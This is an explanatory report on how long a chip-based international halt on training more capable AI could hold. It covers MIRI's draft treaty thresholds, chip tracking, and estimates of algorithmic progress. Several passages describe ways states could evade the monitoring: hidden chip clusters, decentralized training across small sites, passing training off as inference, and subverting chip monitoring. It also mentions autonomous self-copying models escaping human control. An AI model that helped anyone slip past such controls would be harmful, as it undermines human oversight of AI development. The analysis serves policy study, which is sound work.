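# How long a compute-based halt on AI could hold: falling training requirements, untracked chips and hidden training

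## How a halt built on chips would work and how it could weaken

A compute-based halt is a proposed worldwide ban on building more capable artificial intelligence, which governments would enforce by controlling the computer chips that AI developers need. One detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect that an AI much smarter than humans, built with present methods, would most likely cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this version as a draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead the ban. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train stronger ones.

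### Training, inference and the counting of operations

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a network. During training, a computer feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Anyone who copies the final weights has the model. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

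Training takes far more hardware than inference. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Most of the computing happens in pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text, images or sound. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

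Researchers measure all this in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the training compute of a model is the total FLOP that went into training it. That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example that separates them: an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it gets through about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. For a whole training run the sum is

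training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × time.

Chips are now usually compared with the H100, a later Nvidia chip that the MIRI draft rates at 989 trillion operations per second. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips, of any make, with the computing power of one H100.

The formula shows why developers need so many chips at once. The largest training run known to the research organization Epoch AI produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 working at half its rated speed would need some 32,000 years for that. Developers cannot make up for a shortage of chips by training for much longer, since Epoch AI expects, for economic reasons, that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training Grok 4 in nine months would take roughly 43,000 H100s at that speed. Earlier runs used fewer chips. Rahman's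 *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports 800 chips for a Google model in 2016 and 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

### Why the limit falls on computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. Tests after training are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and behavior in real use. Even a reliable test after training would come too late for this kind of ban, because the weights would already exist.

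A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and an outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Training compute also bears some relation to capability. Heim and Koessler point to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller errors as their training compute rises. For these reasons, regulators already use compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer who uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission and test the model for serious risks.

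A halt would rely on training compute as a measure much more than the AI Act does. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They think compute alone should generally not determine which restrictions apply, since it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for harm, though they accept precautionary restrictions that regulators can lift later. MIRI in effect replies that setting the limit too high is the worse mistake, because it could lead to human extinction, while setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful models. That argument depends on the premise that AI could cause extinction. Someone who expects milder harms has little reason to accept a ban based on so rough a measure.

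A halt must also define which computation counts toward its limits. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because later refinement usually added around 1 percent more computation. That advice is now outdated, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The MIRI draft therefore counts every process that optimizes a model's weights, which covers post-training but not computation at the time of use.

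### Count, gather, cap

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the general case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer and add up their computing capacity. Thousands of chips in one building also draw so much electricity that the building is hard to hide. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty states that software is considerably harder to police than nuclear weapons.

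To begin the halt, governments would count existing chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory declarations, data on power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only the new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old, because the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total.

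Owners would then gather their chips into declared data centers. Big centers could stay where they are and in private hands, but inspectors would have continuing physical access to them because present chips cannot be reliably monitored remotely. An owner could avoid remote monitoring by not installing the software it requires. Gathering the chips in a few known places would also make it easier for other states to disable them if their owner broke the treaty. Small groups of chips could remain outside these centers. An unmonitored cluster is any group of connected AI chips that inspectors do not watch, whether it is small enough to be legal or has been hidden.

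The last part of the halt is a cap on training. The MIRI draft forbids new training above 10^24 FLOP, its Strict Threshold, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, its Monitored Threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the Strict Threshold allows. Inspectors can enforce these limits directly in declared data centers. Elsewhere, enforcement depends on the limit on cluster size. With few chips, a developer can increase total compute only by training for longer, which makes a forbidden run impractically slow. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since better methods would let a developer achieve more with the compute that remains legal.

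### Why the supply chain makes this conceivable

New AI chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, most on a manufacturing process that perhaps two or three plants support. Two or three companies dominate production of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the weight of each machine at about 200 tons and estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain. However, Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging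 supply chain of its own, which already makes some notable AI chips.

Ownership is less concentrated than manufacture, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Inspectors would have little trouble finding the largest sites. A single AI chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so a center with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, which requires large transmission lines and produces heat that can be detected. Chips in the remaining 29 percent would be harder to find, and by the argument about absolute numbers, they matter most. Barnett judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips that manufacturers have already sold and distributed.

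### Two conditions, and how each can fail

Barnett says a training threshold works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the threshold is harmless.

A model must meet a strict standard to count as harmless here. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that only sped up AI research a great deal would count as catastrophically dangerous under the second condition.

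The condition about clusters fails if large numbers of chips go uncounted. Smugglers may move them without leaving records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile them or refuse to open military sites. The condition also fails if the operator of a declared data center passes off training as inference. Either route would give a state room for a covert project, a secret effort to train AI in breach of the agreement. A subtler route is decentralized training, in which a developer trains one model on chips at several sites joined by ordinary network links. Each site may be small enough to be legal even though the total far exceeds the cap. Possible countermeasures include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their maximum size, and having internet providers watch for suspicious traffic, though Barnett admits that a competent adversary might evade this monitoring.

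Algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, works against both conditions. Barnett cites estimates of its historical speed that range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. Once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold, the treaty's authorities can lower the threshold. That would restore the rule in monitored data centers but change nothing on unmonitored clusters, where nobody is there to apply it. The authorities would have to track down ever smaller groups of chips, and if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controlling compute would probably be infeasible. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But they are writing about a threshold that selects models for closer scrutiny,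 where a late adjustment means some missed paperwork. A late adjustment is more serious under a halt because it could allow someone to train a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

Current "reasoning" models also do better when they run for longer, so a model that looks harmless under the training cap might become dangerous with enough computation at the time of use, known as inference. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if dangerous amounts of inference still need clusters large enough that inspectors would already be watching them.

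### How the failures compound

Barnett lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option of a halt. Five are political, and the other ten concern chips, methods and models. He marks which of those ten can cause or worsen others. These are his judgments, and he doesn't give probabilities. He works for the organization that drafted the treaty.

| Pathway | Can it be reversed? | May directly cause | Makes worse |
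|---|---|---|---|
| States cannot track existing chips | With difficulty | A dangerous model | Decentralized training, algorithmic progress, failure of research limits |
| States cannot track new chip production | With difficulty | A dangerous model | Decentralized training, algorithmic progress, failure of research limits |
| Operators subvert chip monitoring | Yes | A dangerous model | Decentralized training |
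| Decentralized training | With difficulty | A dangerous model | Algorithmic progress, release of a dangerous model |
| Algorithmic progress | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | Decentralized training |
| New AI methods and heavier use of inference | Almost impossible | A dangerous model | |
| Research limits fail | With difficulty | Decentralized training, algorithmic progress, new AI methods | |
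| Someone trains a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Its release, release of autonomous models | Failure of research limits |
| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | | Failure of research limits |
| Someone releases an autonomous model, able to copy itself and keep running without people | Almost impossible | | |

Untracked chips and algorithmic progress multiply each other's effect on a halt. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train (nobody knows the true figure). Running for a year at half their rated speed, 1,000 hidden H100s deliver about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and 10,000 deliver about 1.6 × 10^26, so neither stock is enough. If methods then improve tenfold, the model takes only 10^26 FLOP. The owner of 10,000 chips can now train it within the year, while the owner of 1,000 is still short by a factor of six. The same discovery can therefore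 be tolerable when there are few untracked chips but end the halt when there are many. Decentralized training adds to the problem because it lets a covert project combine chips that would otherwise be separate small clusters.

Leakage, the escape of chips, methods or weights from the agreement's controls, is therefore more serious for methods than for chips, and most serious for weights. Inspectors who find a hidden data center can monitor its chips, but they cannot withdraw a training method that has been published. The weights of the top openly released models take up around one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Inspectors would then have to police inference, even on clusters of a few chips. If the model could also do AI research, limits on human researchers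 would be much less effective and algorithmic progress would speed up again.

Inspectors might have little warning of this. They can count chips and add up FLOP, but both of Barnett's conditions depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which inspectors have no way to measure. He concludes that governments may learn where that threshold was only after someone has crossed it.

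## MIRI's draft agreement and its compute limits

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 with exact limits, which they ask readers to treat as guesses that need more study. In April 2026, MIRI widened the definition of a chip cluster because the original wording left a loophole. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats the limits.

### Limits on training

The draft agreement would ban training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. To get approval, a developer would first send the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the international agency that would administer the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The agency could monitor the run and pause it, and the developer could use only training methods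 from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. The agency could also make exceptions for specialized systems, for instance in medicine.

Any AI development that broke these limits without authorization would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the violator intended. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

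A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but governments can stop people from using large amounts of computation to improve them. Without the separate limit, a developer could legally add almost 10^24 FLOP of training to a strong existing model.

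The draft also specifies how to count operations. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. The H100's rated speed is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. The agency would count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would therefore finish sooner but would not get a larger allowance.

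### Limits on chips

Outside declared facilities, an owner could keep a cluster with the computing power of at most 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Two servers with eight H100s each could be in the same building, but if the owner added a third, all of them would have to be registered. Chips in different places would also count as one cluster if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Home internet connections are slower than that, so ordinary people would not create an illegal cluster by accident.

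This limit originally referred only to computing speed. A cluster now also exceeds it if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the limit was changed because the old wording left room for decentralized training on many groups of chips, each below the speed limit. The draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors had found one group, its owner could have denied doing anything wrong.

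Governments would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every cluster above the limit, bring it into a declared facility and enter it in a register. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move registered chips would have to apply for the agency's approval 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise repair it and use it in secret.

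A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

Inspectors at the declared facilities would mainly have to tell training from inference. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow cables could run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could receive less intrusive treatment, although Scher and colleagues recognize that other members might find this unfair.

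Letting chips exist makes the halt easier to abandon. At the speeds assumed in the draft, 100,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months, so other governments would have little time to react if a state openly broke the agreement. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors preferred to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models. They are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a state that broke the agreement.

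### Sixteen chips for 730 days

To work out how slow a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be, Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips that achieve half their top speed. Sixteen H100s then deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second,

and the time they need to reach the Strict Threshold is

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days.

The Monitored Threshold is a hundred times lower, so the same chips reach it in 7.3 days. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and how hard the authors think such clusters are to find. It also gives the date by which governments are expected to have registered clusters of each size, according to an appendix to the draft.

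| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Difficulty of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
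| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 730 days | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never | |

The cluster limit protects the Strict Threshold much better than the two lower thresholds. A legal cluster can pass the Monitored Threshold in about a week, and the draft agreement accepts that people could do this on undeclared chips. The same cluster can use up the whole allowance for further training of an existing model in 73 days, so the limit doesn't make such training impractical. The memory limit helps a little here, because the weights of the largest open models would fill most of the allowed memory and training needs memory for much more than weights, but smaller models would still fit.

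MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". According to the notes to the draft, MIRI chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find, which would make a lower limit even less feasible to enforce. MIRI leaves open that the agency might one day have to reduce the limit to eight chips, at which point a run to the Strict Threshold would take four years.

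The design therefore has to tolerate some small hidden clusters. It relies on them being slow and assumes that whatever they can train is harmless. MIRI adds that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and that someone might detect it before it ended. But slowness deters a government less than it deters a company. Epoch AI's nine-month limit on useful training runs is based on economic reasons, which may not matter much to a state that is secretly racing its rivals.

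Inspectors would still have to find the medium-sized clusters. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass the Strict Threshold in 12 days and one of 100 in four months, so the delay gives little protection. Scher and colleagues are also less sure that anyone can find clusters of these sizes. A cheat might not need to steal a ready-made cluster, because the draft does not register every chip, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone buys loose chips and connects them. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain uncounted once the clusters are registered.

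The draft is inconsistent about when clusters must be in declared facilities. Its main text requires this of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents after 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100. The appendix's deadlines fall just before a cluster of the stated size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but a slightly smaller cluster has a much later deadline. The owner of 990 hidden H100s would have until day 100, enough for about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The owner of 99 could reach about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the second year. Developers had already trained models on that scale by 2025, so the delay would do limited harm at first, but it would become more dangerous if training methods had improved a great deal before the agreement began.

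### Why 10^24

MIRI did not set the Strict Threshold by estimating where danger begins. Scaling laws let companies predict a large model's error rate from small experiments, but MIRI explains that this is little help in setting a limit, because an error rate does not show whether a model could, for example, do AI research on its own. The laws also assume fixed methods and data, and both were improving rapidly when MIRI wrote. Better predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement.

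The team therefore started from existing models that did not appear dangerous in the relevant sense. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The Strict Threshold is a little below both, and a training run at that threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI wanted a margin because it thought the strongest models of the time might be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to admit that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. The team also thought it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research by themselves within a couple of years.

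MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses could want a compute limit so low that no new model ever surpassed the existing ones. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger begins somewhere above the best existing models. It recommends staying below those models only because it does not know how far above them the danger begins.

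Part of the margin would disappear before the agreement began. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 used only four times as much compute as the limit allows, so at this rate a legal run could match it after about 15 months. After two years, developers could legally train models somewhat better than DeepSeek-R1, though still far behind Grok 4. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend, which would use up the margin sooner.

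MIRI calls its choice a gamble. Governments that adopted these limits would be betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with better methods developed illegally. The lower figure applies to illegal methods because inspectors check every declared run above the Monitored Threshold and would notice a technique not on the approved list.

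The draft bans research into more efficient training methods, but hidden chips make relying on that ban riskier because no inspector checks the techniques used on them. Someone with 16 hidden H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, fifty times the Monitored Threshold. MIRI acknowledges that unmonitored chips would remain a problem and is most concerned about large covert clusters, but small ones also matter if their operators have a good enough secret method.

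### Should a plan depend on limits that are hard to enforce?

When MIRI posted its reasoning on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the limits should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. The commenter thinks training a superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 27 hours. Policing computation on that scale would be very impractical, so the commenter thinks a plan should not require it.

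MIRI accepted that ease of monitoring favors higher limits but decided not to give this much weight. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. Another commenter pointed out that the European Union's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's, and that a California law, SB 53, uses a threshold a hundred times higher than MIRI's to define frontier models. The commenter suspected that politicians had chosen those figures because they were politically feasible. MIRI replied that its post could be useful because it concentrates on safety.

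MIRI's answer works well for declared data centers. Inspectors are already on site there, so they can stop a run of 10^24 FLOP as easily as one of 10^26, and a higher limit would only make more capable models legal. The objection is more serious for hidden chips, because if the rule is hard to enforce, honest governments give up training that dishonest ones can continue in secret. Raising the limit would make some of that secret training legal but would not make hidden clusters easier to find, so it would not solve the problem.

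If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train dangerous AI, as in the commenter's example, no halt that works through chips would hold, wherever its limits were set. Scher and colleagues similarly concede that approaches to AI other than deep learning (the present method of training large neural networks) would probably need far less computation, and that the agreement would fail if such approaches succeeded. They therefore don't claim that their plan covers every case. Their limits make sense if dangerous AI needs a lot of computation, and the disagreement is largely about how safe that assumption is.

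### Who could lower the limits, and on what evidence

If training became more efficient, the agency's Director-General could propose lower limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research without prior approval. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

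Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it makes tightening them equally hard. If tests showed that 10^23 FLOP had become enough to train a dangerous model, the Director-General could lower the Strict Threshold that day. But the limit would return to 10^24 a month later if either government distrusted the tests or wanted to continue its own training.

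Lowering the limit on cluster size would take longer to put into practice than lowering the training threshold. If the Director-General cut the limit from 16 chips to eight, governments would have to find all the clusters between those sizes and bring them under monitoring. The draft allows 120 days for the same task at the start of the agreement, but an emergency change lasts only 30 days without the council's approval.

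The agency would get its evidence for such decisions mainly from testing new models. It could examine any model trained in a declared run to learn what a given amount of compute achieves. It would also watch for better ways of using old models, such as a new style of prompt that greatly improves their results. Scher and colleagues expect the tests to keep the agency "(somewhat) up to date" with any progress that continues despite the research ban.

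Declared runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only approved methods, so tests on the resulting models mostly show what those methods can do. They would not reveal a better technique used in a covert project. The agency would have to learn of it from a whistleblower, an intelligence service or a developer who carelessly used it in a declared run. Test results also differ from real use, and MIRI notes that current tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

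The limits could also become unsafe with little warning, because progress in reducing training compute is not always steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer network design, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The full review conferences would be much too slow to respond, since they would take place every three years, and a threefold annual improvement compounds to a factor of 27 in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

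### How long the authors expect it to last

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, but they admit that making it last as long as necessary "may not be practical". Two of the dangers they name are countries that stay outside and covert projects by governments that have joined. They designed the inspections and penalties to prevent both, but say it is hard to predict how well these would work. National leaders might eventually have to compare the risk that a covert project succeeds with the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. They could face that choice on suspicion alone, because a government that cannot reliably find clusters of 100 or 1,000 chips cannot be sure its rival has none.

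Scher and colleagues' confidence in the agreement also depends on an early start. In 2025 they wrote that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" and that advances in AI could make it less effective. They kept that wording in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, eight months after the paper first appeared. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, developers would by then have needed only about half as much as at first publication.

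## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

The threefold yearly fall in that calculation is an older estimate, based on data that end in 2023. Newer estimates range from about 6-fold to 60-fold a year. The difference matters for a halt because MIRI's two training thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, and at the fastest rate the compute needed for a given capability would fall that far in little more than a year.

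### Ways of measuring the fall

Researchers rate a better training method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if the method reaches the same result as the old one with half the training compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement, from 2020, in which Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, a halving about every 16 months. Such results depend heavily on the target, because early methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Later methods therefore look only slightly better when the target is easy, but when it is hard, nearly all the progress is attributed to them.

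Most later estimates come from records of existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an openly opinionated review of the research, describes two ways of using them. A researcher can plot the models that reached a chosen level of capability with less and less compute and measure the slope of the line, or fit an equation that links compute, capability and date. Both require knowing each model's training compute, which companies often keep secret. A few groups instead run experiments, training small models with and without a particular invention. These experiments isolate the cause of a gain, but only in models small enough for the group to afford.

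### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law,

error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the records. They then let N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a newer model counts as if it were larger and had read more text than it really had. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this growth converts into a saving of compute. In their preferred fit, the compute needed for a given error rate halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7 times a year that people usually round to 3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3 down to 1.8 times a year.

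The 2024 paper's equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, according to a review by Epoch AI whose author co-wrote the 2024 paper. The paper covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the post-training that produces today's reasoning models.

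*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem with the records. AI tests soon become too easy, so old and new models rarely have scores on the same tests. With funding from Google DeepMind, the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put models and tests on a single scale. In their equation, a model's score depends on its capability minus the test's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal.

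To get from capability to compute, they used a second equation,

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of a model's methods. Models in one family share their methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives k. With k known, the team could calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the yearly saving in compute (as a logarithm), so a modest error in k changes the answer a great deal. The main estimate is 6 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50 depending on the model family. Two other calculations on their data gave central figures of 20 and 10.

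The highest estimate comes from MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who is also the first author of the draft agreement, objected that the team had estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families. He instead took Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. At each score level, he kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them.

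The median of Scher's slopes is 16-fold a year. The figure of 60 is a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, and one score level raises it a lot. The slope at that level is about 30,000-fold a year, partly because the line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute, and continues with a model Anthropic released about a week later that used much less. Scher points out that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without this level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold a year.

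A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for most of the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44 times a year and the same median of 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections stood: developers increasingly tune models to the tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more computation each time they run. The commenter still agreed that 3 was too low. Scher's overall estimate is about 20 times a year, rather than 60, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

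DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher forecast that a year later somebody would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter forecast 3 × 10^23. Both figures are well below MIRI's Strict Threshold. If the requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would still be slightly above the threshold at that point.

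Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This covers all training, including post-training. The author says his number might change from day to day and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He relies mainly on different methods all giving estimates of several-fold a year. Comparisons of individual models give similar rates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test after the same amount of training compute, which implies a 2-fold to 5-fold fall a year.

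Agreement between published figures can also be accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources whose estimates imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The 8-month figure is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but the 7.5-month figure comes from the falling price of running models, so it does not independently confirm the 8-month figure.

### Catching up and moving ahead

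"Catch-up" in Scher's title refers to how soon others can reach a capability with less compute than the first developer used. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. It is harder to measure because nobody in 2012 trained an enormous model with that year's methods, so researchers have to guess from smaller models how well one would have done.

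Catching up can be quicker because the leader has shown that the goal is possible and because its model can help. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT while using 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

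The estimates treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models in 2025 because the compute used to train the stronger models they learned from would distort the figures. Scher included them because existing models will normally be available to help train later ones. The choice may not matter much, because developers often do not disclose distillation, which makes it impossible to exclude completely, and because Scher notes that the 2025 results were similar when Ho's team left the distilled models in.

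Which rate applies to a halt depends on whether a covert project is trying to match a model that already exists. If it is, the catch-up rate applies, because the project can learn from whatever the developer published and from the model's outputs, if it has access to them. But MIRI hopes that dangerous capabilities begin above the best existing models, where a covert project would have no stronger model to copy. As Epoch AI explains, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability but does not give access to a higher one. Using a rate of 60 times a year for a model that nobody has built yet therefore probably exaggerates the danger. If the halt began only after someone had trained a model with dangerous capabilities, the higher figures would apply.

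### What each rate does to the thresholds

If a capability takes C0 FLOP today and methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 ÷ r^t.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log F ÷ log r years to fall by a factor of F. The table gives this time for the hundredfold gap between the Strict and the Monitored Threshold, and for the larger gap between Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the Strict Threshold.

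| Fall per year | Source | Time to halve | Hundredfold fall | From Grok 4 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 16× | Scher, median | 3.0 months | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 2.0 months | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

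Once the compute needed has fallen a hundredfold, a model that used to take the full 10^24 FLOP would need no approval, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week instead of two years. At the rates in Epoch AI's interval, 2 to 50 times a year, that fall would take between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

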